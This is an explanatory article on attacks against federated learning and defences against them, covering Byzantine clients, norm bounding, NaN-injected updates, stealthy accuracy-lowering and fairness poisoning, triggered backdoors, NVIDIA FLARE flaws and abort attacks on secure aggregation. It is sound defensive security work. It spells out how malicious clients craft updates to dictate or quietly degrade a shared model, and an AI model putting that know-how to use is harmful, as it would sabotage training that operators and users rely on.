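# Availability and integrity attacks on federated learning: keeping distributed training usable and keeping its outputs correct

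## How federated training works and how one client can disrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change to the model's parameters, the *update*. A central server combines the updates into an improved model and sends it out again, often for thousands of rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. The messages and photographs on a phone would make good training data for a keyboard or a photo app, but they are private, and there are a lot of them. Google now trains parts of its Gboard keyboard this way. Hospitals have also used it to train a brain-tumour model together without pooling patient records.

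Federated learning is designed so that the server never receives the training data. This also creates the security problem, because the server cannot directly check that an update came from honest training on real examples.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into five steps.

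1. The server picks a random sample of the clients that are eligible at that moment. A phone might count as eligible only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The sampled clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. Its update is the new parameters minus the ones it downloaded.
4. The clients send in their updates and the server takes a weighted average. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported.
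5. The server adds the average to the shared model.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, express the last two steps in a formula equivalent to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k\in S_t} p_k\,\Delta w_t^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N_t}$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the lists of all the model's parameters before and after round $t$. $S_t$ is the set of clients sampled in that round, and $k$ is any one of them. $\Delta w_t^k$ is client $k$'s update, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds. $N_t$ is the total number of examples across the sampled clients, so the weight $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of that total. The server learning rate $\eta$ scales the whole step; with $\eta = 1$, the new model is exactly the weighted average of the clients' locally trained models.

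Suppose an update from a client with 300 examples would raise a parameter by 0.2, and an update from a client with 100 examples would lower the same parameter by 0.2. The first update counts three times as much as the second, so the parameter goes up by 0.1.

A client can send either a single gradient or the result of many training steps. A gradient is the direction in which the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answers are) rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient on its data and the server takes one step. In FedAvg, each client takes many steps before it reports. If it makes $E$ passes over its $n_k$ examples in batches of size $B$, it takes $E n_k / B$ steps. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, each client held roughly 100 images of handwritten digits and made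 five passes in batches of 20, or about 25 steps a round.

Clients do extra local work to reduce communication, which limits training on phones more than computation does. With this approach, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with ordinary synchronised gradient descent. They also tested whether averaging separately trained networks works. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the combined network performed badly. When the two had started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg matches the second case because every client in a round starts from the same parameters.

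### Many phones or a few institutions

*Cross-device* systems train on phones and other consumer devices, while *cross-silo* systems join a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals. For phones, Avent and colleagues give a population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and training lasting 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part at most once, the server typically can't address it individually, and 5% or more of the phones in a round can be expected to drop out. A cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 members. The server can address each one individually, and most take part in every round.

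An attacker's chance of taking part in a given round therefore differs between the two settings. If an attacker controls one phone in a thousand and the server samples 1,000 phones a round, each round includes one malicious phone on average, and about 63% of rounds include at least one. In a population of ten million phones, however, the attacker would have to control 10,000 of them to reach that share. A single dishonest hospital in a federation of ten takes part in every round.

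How hard it is to take control of a client depends on who runs it. The European Union (2025), in a data-protection guide to federated learning, notes that phone owners generally lack the expertise and resources that organisations put into security. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that tampering with updates is impractical in cross-silo systems, where the clients are institutions, because an attacker would have to break into a company with professionally maintained software or persuade a member to risk breach of contract and criminal liability. This judgement about incentives depends heavily on the contracts. A federation of strangers' rented machines has few clients, like a cross-silo system, but may have neither the contracts nor the maintained software.

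### Honest clients disagree

Clients' data differ, so their updates differ even when everyone is honest. To make this exact, let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss on client $k$'s data. Training tries to minimise the weighted sum

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $n$ the total number of examples. If somebody had dealt the examples out to clients at random, each $F_k$ would be a noisy copy of $f$ and the honest gradients would agree up to that noise. Real clients collect their own data, and then $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad stand-in for $f$. *Heterogeneity* is the amount by which honest clients' gradients differ for this reason.

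Data differs across clients in several ways. Photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and from zoos, so some clients have a label that others never see. People write the same word with a different slant or stroke width. The same sentence may call for a different next word depending on who is typing. Some clients have far more data than others. Phones also tend to qualify for training at night, so each round draws more heavily on certain longitudes. Clients' models drift further apart the more local training steps they take before reporting.

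An update that looks nothing like the rest may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, such as the only client with pictures of kangaroos. The server can't look at the pictures to find out which, so attacks are hard to detect.

### Tampering with the data or with the update

An attacker can interfere at two points. In *data poisoning* the attacker inserts or alters training examples, for instance by labelling green cars as birds, and the client's software then trains on them as normal. In *model poisoning* the attacker controls the client itself and can send any update, with or without training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction and finds model poisoning most prevalent in federated learning, where clients send updates directly, and in attacks through software suppliers.

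Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because an attacker who controls the client can send any update that bad data would produce, without using the data. But bad data can't produce every update the attacker could send. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so there are many updates that no such image can produce.

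This makes data poisoning weaker, but by less than researchers had assumed, at least for an attacker with good access. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) started from a malicious gradient and searched for images whose own gradient came close to it. By poisoning as few as 1% of the training points, they reduced an image classifier to random guessing, although direct gradient attacks were still more effective overall. Their attacker also knows the model's current parameters and prepares fresh poison at every step, which is far more than someone who slips false records into a hospital database once can do. *Back to the Drawing Board* reports that the best data-poisoning attacks of its time had no impact on cross-silo training, even with plain averaging. The two results concern attackers with very different access, and a member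 institution that recomputes its poison every round would be closer to the first.

### Why the average fails

Distributed computing researchers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may send anything. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The traitors represent faulty components that give conflicting information to different parts of a computer system.

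A Byzantine client need not be malicious, because the definition only says that there is no limit on what the client may send. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists stalled processes and biased data sampling among the practical causes. A defence that works against Byzantine clients therefore covers both bugs and sabotage.

Their Lemma 1 shows that averaging is no such defence. They consider a reliable server that receives vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ from $n$ clients and combines them as $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are fixed and none of them is zero. Let $u$ be any vector the attacker would like the server to end up with. If client $n$ is the attacker, it sends

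$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the combination equals $u$ exactly. For a plain average every weight is $1/n$, and the formula becomes

$$V_n = n\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

The attacker sends $n$ times the target $u$, minus the sum of the other clients' updates. When the server adds up all the updates, the others cancel, and dividing by $n$ leaves $u$. So one client can dictate the result of every round, however many clients there are, and can prevent training from ever converging. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets doesn't help, since the lemma allows any non-zero weights. If the server accepts each client's reported dataset size $n_k$ without checking it, the attacker can inflate that as well. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which client is the attacker.

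A small example with a single parameter makes the scale clear. Eight honest clients send

0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

These add up to 8, so their mean is 1.0, and honest training would raise the parameter by about 1. If two attackers join and each sends −100, the total becomes 8 − 200 = −192, and the average of the ten updates is −19.2. The server then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, by nearly twenty times the honest mean.

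If the attackers wanted an average of exactly −1 instead, by the lemma their two updates would have to sum to 10 × (−1) − 8 = −18, so each could send −9.

An attacker needs to know the other updates to hit a target exactly. Blanchard and colleagues assume their attacker has this knowledge, but a real client usually won't. An attacker can still ruin a round without it, as the attackers who sent −100 did while knowing nothing about the other eight. Late in training, an attacker can also get close to a target without knowing the other updates. Sun and colleagues point out that honest updates are small once the model has nearly converged, so the attacker can ignore them and send about $n$ times the target.

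In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, and the comparison lists no security guarantee for 11 of them. The other three include robust aggregation rules, which replace the average with a combination that outliers affect less.

### Limiting the length of an update

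The cheapest repair keeps the average and limits what any one client can put into it. *Norm bounding* shrinks every update that is longer than a fixed limit $M$ before the server averages:

$$\Delta w_t^k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta w_t^k}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta w_t^k\|_2 / M\right)}$$

The norm $\|\Delta w_t^k\|_2$ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length is below $M$, the formula divides by 1 and leaves the update unchanged. If the length is above $M$, the formula shortens the update to length $M$ and keeps its direction. A server could instead reject long updates, but an attacker who knows the limit will stay just under it, and either policy will then accept the update unchanged.

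With $M = 1.5$ in the example, the honest updates are unchanged, each −100 becomes −1.5, and the average is (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5. Training moves in the right direction again, but at half the speed it would without the attackers.

The length limit must be high enough to accommodate honest clients' updates. In Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiments, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds, and a limit of 3 had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. The server must also be able to measure each update's length, which is harder under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

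With equal weights, a bounded client can shift the average by at most $M/n$ per round, and $f$ of them together by at most $fM/n$. That rules out the −19.2 but not a steady push over many rounds. In a model with millions of parameters, honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel, while the attackers can all push the same way every round. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes an attack that succeeds under a tight norm bound even when the attacker takes part in only a few rounds, and concludes that norm bounding is necessary but must be combined with other defences. NIST likewise rates clipping as a partial mitigation that usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

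An *availability attack* aims to stop the training or make the model useless. An *integrity attack* aims to make the model give wrong answers on inputs the attacker chooses while otherwise working normally.

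## Deciding which failure to defend against

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues distinguished availability attacks from integrity attacks before federated learning existed, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They were writing about programs that learn to tell normal network traffic from break-in attempts. An integrity attack makes such a detector pass a break-in as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed break-ins and false alarms, that the detector becomes useless. The attacker may simply want the administrators to switch it off.

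Their scheme also separates attacks on one or a few inputs from attacks on a broad class of inputs. An availability attack can therefore make the system unusable for just one person or service. Most of the later disagreement about terms concerns these narrowly targeted availability attacks.

In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) revised the definitions so that an integrity attack works through missed threats and an availability attack denies service, usually through false alarms. They illustrated both with a spam filter. In the integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will let the advertisement through. In the availability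 attack, the spammer fills spam with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate them with spam and blocks normal mail.

A photo classifier has no "threat" class, so these definitions don't carry over directly. NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem. It defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly against its intended purpose and give answers that suit the attacker. The taxonomy lists model poisoning under both headings, so a defender who knows that an attacker can tamper with updates still doesn't know which failure to expect. It also counts some attacks on finished models as availability attacks, in which someone sends queries that waste the model's time or energy, and protecting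 the training process does nothing against these.

### Three questions about an attack

For federated learning, *Back to the Drawing Board* sorts attacks by three questions about the attacker's aim:

1. Does the model fail on ordinary inputs, which denies service to ordinary users, or does it misjudge an input that somebody has crafted?
2. Does it fail on a small or specific set of inputs, or on most of them?
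3. Does the attacker want one particular wrong answer, or will any wrong answer do?

Suppose the phones of a photo app's users jointly train a model to sort pictures into ten categories, including cars, ships and birds. Here are four things that attackers who control some of the phones could do to the model.

| Attack | Inputs that fail | How many | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send random noise as updates | Ordinary photos | Most | Any |
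| Make the model fail on ships | Ordinary photos | One class | Any, or a chosen one |
| Make it label cars as birds if the background has stripes (a semantic backdoor) | Ordinary photos that happen to fit | Few | "Bird" |
| Make it label any photo as a bird if a small letter F appears in the corner (an artificial trigger) | Photos that the attacker has marked | Any marked photo | "Bird" |

The noise is an availability attack, and the letter F is an integrity attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* calls the letter F "indiscriminate" because the mark works on any picture it is added to, although it does not affect unmarked pictures.

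The other two attacks could be classed as attacks on either availability or integrity. The same malicious updates could produce a model that fails a user who happens to photograph her car in front of a striped wall, and that also lets an attacker get a car past an automatic check by parking it there. The paper's text allows both readings, but its diagram lists failures on one class and semantic backdoors only under availability.

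For someone defending the app, it makes more sense to group the semantic backdoor with the artificial-trigger backdoor. Neither will noticeably change the app's accuracy on a normal test set, so the operator has to look for both in other ways.

### Conflicting terms

Authors disagree about which attacks count as integrity attacks and which as availability attacks. NIST treats a poisoning attack on a few chosen samples as an integrity violation, whereas *Back to the Drawing Board* may call it an availability attack. Bouaziz and colleagues rank attacks by severity, from integrity attacks that make a model less reliable to availability attacks that make it plainly unusable. That scale is a poor guide to harm because it ranks a backdoor as the milder attack, even though a backdoor in a medical model could do more damage than a model that nobody can use.

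Papers also often equate availability attacks with untargeted ones. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, describe untargeted attacks as ones that lower a model's overall quality to cause denial of service, and equate targeted attacks with backdoors. That leaves no obvious place for an attack that makes the app fail on ships without aiming for a particular wrong answer. The definition of a backdoor in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) comes close to covering this attack, because it includes hidden trigger patterns that impair performance on particular classes.

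The word "Byzantine" causes the most trouble in practice. A Byzantine client may send anything, including an update that plants a backdoor. But Chen and colleagues' benchmark lists six "backdoor" attacks separately from ten "byzantine" ones, which include random noise and updates with reversed signs. A developer who reads that a defence withstands "Byzantine attacks" should check which attacks the testers used, because good results against noise and reversed signs are little evidence that the defence stops backdoors.

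### Three levels of denial of service

An attacker can deny service at three levels.

One possible failure is that training stops. In a federation of ten hospitals whose server waits for every reply, one hospital can halt training by never answering. Even a sound aggregation rule cannot prevent this, because the server never gets to apply it.

Training may also run without ever converging. The attackers who sent −100 in the earlier ten-client example pushed the model the wrong way, and they could do so again in every round. They could also make it drift without improving. If the server moves the parameters $w$ by a small step $\eta u$, the honest loss changes by approximately

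$$f(w+\eta u) - f(w) \approx \eta\, \nabla f(w)\cdot u,$$

where $\nabla f(w)$ is the gradient of the honest loss. The product is zero when $u$ is at right angles to the gradient. Attackers who can steer the average into such a direction keep the parameters moving while the model learns almost nothing. Bouaziz and colleagues include an attack of this type in their tests.

Training may instead converge to a useless model. The updates shrink and the run appears to have finished, so the operator discovers the problem only when testing the model. For a classifier with $L$ equally common categories, random guessing gives an accuracy of $1/L$, or 10% for the photo app. Zhang and colleagues use this accuracy as the target for their denial-of-service attack.

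Attackers can slow training with smaller malicious updates than they need to reverse it. In the ten-client example, where the honest updates add up to 8, the two attackers each had to send −9 to reverse the step exactly. If each sends only −3.5, the total is 8 − 7 = 1 and the average is 0.1, so training still moves in the right direction but at a tenth of its normal speed. At that rate throughout, a job planned for 1,000 rounds would need about 10,000.

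When an attack slows training, the operator pays for the extra computing. Bouaziz and colleagues treat slowing as an attack in its own right because large models are expensive to train. A proof that training will eventually converge is therefore of limited use to an operator with a budget, who also needs to know how many rounds it will take with attackers present.

### Lowering accuracy by a chosen amount

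Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that aims to reduce a model's accuracy by an exact amount the attacker chooses, say ten percentage points, rather than make the model useless. The malicious clients don't need to know the server's aggregation rule or see other clients' updates.

First they predict the model that honest training would produce next. Every client receives the current model, so the attackers can keep a history of past models and extrapolate from it:

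$$\hat w_{t+1} = \frac{2-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,s^{(1)}_t - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,s^{(2)}_t$$

Here $s^{(1)}_t$ is a running average of the models up to round $t$, and $s^{(2)}_t$ is a running average of that average. The gap between the two shows which way the model has been moving. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest model gets.

Next they train the predicted model to make mistakes, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. They stop when its accuracy on their own validation data falls to the chosen level. The resulting model is $w'$.

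Finally they work out what to send. Suppose $m$ of the $N$ clients are malicious, the server averages with equal weights, and $\Delta$ is the average update that the malicious clients would have sent if they had behaved. Each of them sends

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + \frac{N}{\eta m}\,(w' - \hat w_{t+1}).$$

If the prediction is right, the server's average equals $w'$. With a server learning rate of 1 and 20 malicious clients out of 100, each malicious client adds five times the gap between the bad model and the predicted one. Blanchard and colleagues' lemma uses the same method, but there the attacker knows the other updates instead of relying on a prediction. When the attackers don't know the right multiplier, they raise it from round to round and check the effect on their validation data.

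Zhang and colleagues aimed for drops of 2.5, 5 and 10 points against nine aggregation rules, with 20% of clients malicious. The actual drop was within one point of the target in 22 of the 27 combinations, and the largest miss was 3.29 points. However, 20% is a large share of clients, and the team found that poisoning attacks in general weakened when the server picked clients at random, because the attackers couldn't take part consistently.

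Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, got similar control with 10% of 50 clients. They borrowed a method from control engineering, where a controller repeatedly measures how far a machine is from its desired state and corrects it. Let $e_t = \tilde w - w_t$ be the gap between a deliberately inferior reference model $\tilde w$ and the shared model. The attackers choose updates that make the gap follow

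$$\dot e_t = -k\,e_t - C,$$

where $\dot e_t$ is the rate at which the gap changes. The gap then settles at $-C/k$. A smaller $k$ makes the attack slower and harder to spot, and the attackers can change $C$ midway to aim at a different accuracy. In one image-recognition test with plain averaging, the model reached 66.59% accuracy without an attack. The attackers aimed for 60% and got 59.76%. The older attack ended at 53.19% under the same conditions.

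This is an availability attack by the three questions, because the model fails on ordinary photos of every kind and its errors favor no particular wrong answer. Yet nobody loses access, and the model is far from "effectively unusable", which was the 2006 test. The operator may never find out. *Back to the Drawing Board* describes a handwriting model that could have reached 85% accuracy but ends up between 78% and 82%. The company has no trustworthy benchmark for the task, so it assumes this is the best it can do.

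It is still most useful to class the attack under availability, because the defender is trying to limit how much malicious clients reduce the model's accuracy. But the defender shouldn't expect the loss to be obvious, and finding it requires an independent estimate of the accuracy that honest training would have achieved, perhaps from a smaller model trained on data the operator trusts.

### Harming one group of users

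An attacker can also make the model worse for some users while leaving most unaffected. Rance and Svoboda (2023) suggest a motive in *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*. Several drug companies might train a shared model to predict how drugs interact with their targets in the body, and one company might want the model to work well only for a drug it owns.

Rance and Svoboda tested the idea on images in ten classes. One malicious client trained only on two of the classes, estimated the honest clients' updates from its own data, and scaled its update to outweigh them. With ten clients and an attack that began at round 80, accuracy stayed at 91.6% on the two favoured classes and fell from 90.2% to 0.7% on the other eight. They call the attack "primarily a denial of service" on the data outside the favoured classes.

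The experiment is closer to ordinary sabotage than the motive suggests. Eight of the ten classes failed, which cut overall accuracy from 91% to 19%, a drop any operator would notice. The attacker's task was also easy because all clients took part in every round and the honest clients had similar data.

An attack on a smaller group is harder to detect from overall accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for a group that makes up 5% of the photo app's users, overall accuracy falls by only two points. Several teams have since designed attacks that exploit this. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients minimise their usual loss minus a multiple of a measured gap between groups, so they train for accuracy and unfairness together. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack called EAB-FL, which finds parts of the network that the main task barely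 uses and puts the bias there, leaving overall accuracy intact. It also reports that an attack with a fairness constraint widened the disparity between groups by 90% at its strongest setting.

Some attackers might even improve overall accuracy. *PFAttack* (2024) considers participants who resent a fairness requirement because it reduces the accuracy they get, and who tamper with training to get around it.

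These attacks fit the narrow availability category of 2006, since they make the model fail on ordinary inputs from particular people. They are as hard to see in an overall score as a backdoor, but a defender who knows which groups to compare can find them much more easily, because the failing inputs already exist and there is no trigger to guess. One measure used in *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares how often the model correctly gives a positive answer in each group. If a hiring model accepts 85% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, the gap is 0.25. *FairMean* (2026) reports the lowest accuracy of any client alongside the average, which requires no data on sex or race.

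### What the attacker has to hide

A backdoor is useless if nobody deploys the model, so the attacker needs training to go well and ordinary accuracy to stay high. As Rance and Svoboda point out, honest data rarely contains the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't conflict with what the model learns from other clients. An attack on a whole group of users does conflict with it, because honest clients with data from that group keep sending updates that counteract the attack.

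To use an artificial trigger, the attacker must also get the mark into an input while the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Restricting who can submit inputs may help against an artificial trigger such as the letter F, but it won't help against the striped wall, since any user might photograph one.

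Saboteurs have more freedom to choose whether to hide their attacks. A vandal doesn't care whether the operator notices, while an attacker who wants administrators to switch off a detector needs them to notice that it is failing. A competitor may prefer to reduce a model's performance by a few points of accuracy without being noticed, so that customers go elsewhere. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2010 that undetected failures can be more dangerous, because people who notice a failure may abandon the system while the rest keep relying on it.

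An attacker can pursue several aims at once. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which some malicious clients add noise to their updates while others falsify a sensitive attribute, such as gender, in their training data. An operator who defends only against the most likely aim would miss half of this attack.

A safer approach is to start with what the system has to do, then ask which defences guarantee it. *Back to the Drawing Board* compares the theory behind common defences. The theory for rules such as the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, concerns convergence. The comparison lists no established guarantee for norm bounding. Only certified defences offer guarantees about individual inputs, and these hold only while the number of malicious clients stays below a limit. The two certified defences in the comparison reached 64% and 74% accuracy, compared with 87% for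 plain averaging.

The table lists four goals for a defence. Every model makes some mistakes even without attackers, so the realistic version of the last goal is that malicious clients can't change the model's answer to any input.

| Goal | Attacks it addresses | How to check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish training on time and within budget | Clients that never reply, messages that crash the server, slowing | Rounds completed, cost per unit of progress | The finished model may be useless |
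| Converge | Noise, reversed updates, updates that stall learning | Whether the gradient of the honest loss becomes small | The model may be inaccurate, or contain a backdoor |
| Stay accurate | Convergence to a useless model, a chosen drop in accuracy, harm to one group | Accuracy against a trusted baseline, overall and for each group | Rare or triggered inputs may still get wrong answers |
| Answer correctly on every input | Semantic backdoors, artificial triggers, attacks on single inputs | Searches for triggers, certificates for individual answers | More malicious clients than the defence allows for |

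## Keeping the training process running

A training round can end without a valid model update if clients stop responding, send numbers the server can't add up, or overload it with requests, or if an attacker uses a software flaw to shut the server down. Most safeguards are ordinary engineering, but they are harder to apply when cryptography hides individual updates from the server.

### Clients that drop out or stall

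Servers set a deadline and continue without the clients that miss it, so that one silent client can't halt training. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that adds up clients' updates without revealing any single one to the server, and compares deadlines of 5 and 10 seconds per step with 1,000 simulated clients. The shorter deadline lost more clients but saved little time overall, because each missing client caused extra cryptographic work.

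A deadline also excludes honest people with slow phones or poor connections. If their data differs from everyone else's, the model learns less from them in every round. A deadline that protects availability can therefore make the model worse for these users, much as a fairness attack would.

Over-selection means inviting more clients than the round needs. If the server wants 1,000 updates and expects 5% of clients to drop out, it must invite at least 1,053. It might invite 1,100 to be safe and close the round after the first 1,000 replies. This wastes the work of the remaining clients, which are always the slowest. Over-selection also helps attackers slightly, since a malicious client can skip the training and reply at once. If 50 of the 1,100 invited clients do this, their share rises from 4.5% of those invited to 5% of those accepted.

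Attackers can still stop a round if enough of them stay silent together. If the server invites 1,000 clients and needs 800 replies, and 5% of the honest clients drop out, about 160 silent attackers are enough to make the round fail. A federation of ten hospitals has no spare members to invite, so it needs an agreed minimum number of replies and someone to call any hospital that keeps missing the deadline.

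### Numbers the server can't use

The usual computer format for decimal numbers includes a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which stands for results such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so if one client sends an update full of NaNs and the server averages it with the others, every parameter of the model becomes NaN.

Norm bounding doesn't prevent this. If one entry of an update is infinite, the update's length is infinite too, and the clipping formula divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN. A server that instead rejects any update longer than $M$ will accept one that contains NaN, because the update's length is then NaN and the comparison $\text{NaN} > M$ is false.

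The server should check each update before using it in any calculation. The update needs the right data type and number of entries, and every entry must be finite and within an agreed range. The check takes one pass over the update, so it adds little computation. It will sometimes reject an update from an honest client whose training has gone wrong numerically, but that update would have been useless anyway.

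Range checks matter even when a system uses only whole numbers. Flamingo turns each parameter into a 32-bit whole number by adding a large constant, multiplying by 4,096 and dropping the fraction. Values outside the permitted range can wrap around, like an odometer passing 99,999, and produce a wrong total. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for private statistics whose encoder stops with an error when a value is out of range. This protects against honest mistakes, but the encoder runs on the client, so a malicious client can remove the check.

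### Overloading the server

An attacker can also try to use up the server's memory, bandwidth or computing time. The length of a valid update is known in advance, which makes a size limit easy to set. An update to a model with 500,000 parameters stored as 32-bit numbers takes up 2 megabytes, so the server can cut off a much longer message before storing it. If messages are compressed, the limit must also apply to the expanded data, since a small file can expand into a huge one.

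Other quotas can limit each client to one update per round and restrict how many connections it opens. They only help if an attacker can't easily register thousands of new clients. Quotas based on network addresses can also block honest clients, because many phones may share one address. When clients generate text to train a shared language model, overlong outputs can also waste computing time.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and the state of training, limit the damage when these measures fail. If each round takes a minute and the server saves every 20 rounds, a crash erases at most about 20 minutes of work. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes more storage and time. The operator should keep several checkpoints and test each one, because the latest may already contain NaNs.

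### Software flaws

NVIDIA FLARE is a software kit for building federated learning systems. On 28 April 2026 NVIDIA published records of two serious flaws in it, both affecting all versions before 2.7.2.

NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) describes a flaw in FOBS, the format FLARE uses to encode its messages. An attacker who sends a malicious message may be able to run code on the machine that decodes it. The attacker needs only a low level of access, which an enrolled client might well have. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

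NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) describes a vulnerability in the FLARE Dashboard's user-management system that an attacker can exploit without logging in. Its severity score is 9.8. The possible results listed in the record include data tampering, denial of service, code execution and information disclosure.

Both records rate the possible damage to integrity and availability as high. An attacker who can run code on the aggregation server can stop the training, or could let it finish and then add a backdoor to the model. No aggregation rule could reject that change, because it would be made after aggregation.

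The first safeguard is to install the corrected version, which may mean pausing training while every member of the federation upgrades. Operators can also run the server with as few privileges as possible and use message formats that can hold only numbers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed both flaws the day after publication. It listed no exploitation of either but judged that attackers could automate an attack on the Dashboard.

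### How secure aggregation hides updates

A client's update can reveal information about its data, even though the data never leaves the client. Secure aggregation addresses this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C are adding up their updates, which are 4, 7 and 1. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share 35, and B and C share 50.

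| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 4 | +20, +35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | −20, +50 | 37 |
| C | 1 | −35, −50 | −84 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 59, 37 and −84. It can work out that the total is 12, but not what any one client contributed.

A real update has thousands or millions of entries. Each pair of clients therefore shares a short secret, which both expand into a mask as long as the update. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number, so that a masked entry looks like a random one. Flamingo and the protocol it builds on use messages of the form

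$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} G(r_{ij}) - \sum_{j<i} G(r_{ij}) + G(m_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is client $i$'s update, $r_{ij}$ is the secret it shares with client $j$, and $G$ expands a secret into a mask. The sums run over the clients that share a secret with client $i$. The last term is a personal mask, made from a secret $m_i$ that client $i$ chooses alone.

The personal mask is needed because clients drop out. If C's message never arrives, the server's total is 59 + 37 = 96, although the updates of A and B add up to only 11. The extra 85 comes from the masks they shared with C. Clients prepare for this by splitting their secrets into pieces and distributing them, so that a secret can be rebuilt from enough pieces but a smaller number reveals nothing. The remaining clients can then help the server rebuild C's masks and subtract the 85.

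But C may only have been slow. If its −84 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can calculate −84 + 85 = 1 and read C's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a personal mask. The other clients help the server remove either a client's personal mask or its shared ones, but never both.

### How one client can spoil the sum

If C ignores the agreed masks and sends 816 instead of −84, the total becomes 912. The server may suspect an error, since 912 is unusually large for the sum of three small updates. But the total would be the same if A had sent 959 or B had sent 937. Honest messages also look random, so the server can't tell from the messages which client sent the wrong value.

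C could also have produced the same message by using the correct masks and reporting an update of 901 instead of 1. Checking the masks therefore achieves little unless the server can also check the updates.

A malicious client can also interfere with the recovery of masks by sending a false piece when the server asks for a piece of another client's secret. The server may then rebuild the wrong secret and get a meaningless total, or fail to rebuild any secret and have to abandon the round.

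Ma and colleagues define two goals for protocols in which some clients may be malicious. With *guaranteed output delivery*, the protocol always produces the correct result. With *detect-and-abort*, the server can detect an incorrect result, but the protocol doesn't then produce a correct one. Flamingo's basic version achieves neither. An extended version achieves detect-and-abort, though the server still can't tell which client cheated.

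Detect-and-abort protects the model from a corrupted sum, but it lets an attacker easily deny service. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *EIFFeL* that a server that can detect bad inputs but not remove them has to abandon the round even if only one input is bad. The attacker can then send another bad input in the next round.

The damage depends on how often an attacker takes part. In the earlier example, the server sampled 1,000 phones a round and one phone in a thousand was malicious. If every malicious phone forced an abort, only the 37% of rounds with no malicious phones would succeed, and training would take nearly three times as long. If one phone in a hundred were malicious, only about one round in 23,000 would succeed. A dishonest hospital that takes part in every round can block training completely.

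### Removing the client that cheats

To deliver a result every time, the protocol has to identify bad messages and leave them out of the sum. It can do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement about its secret data without revealing the data. Checking clients' updates this way, for example to confirm that each is within the norm bound, is called input validation.

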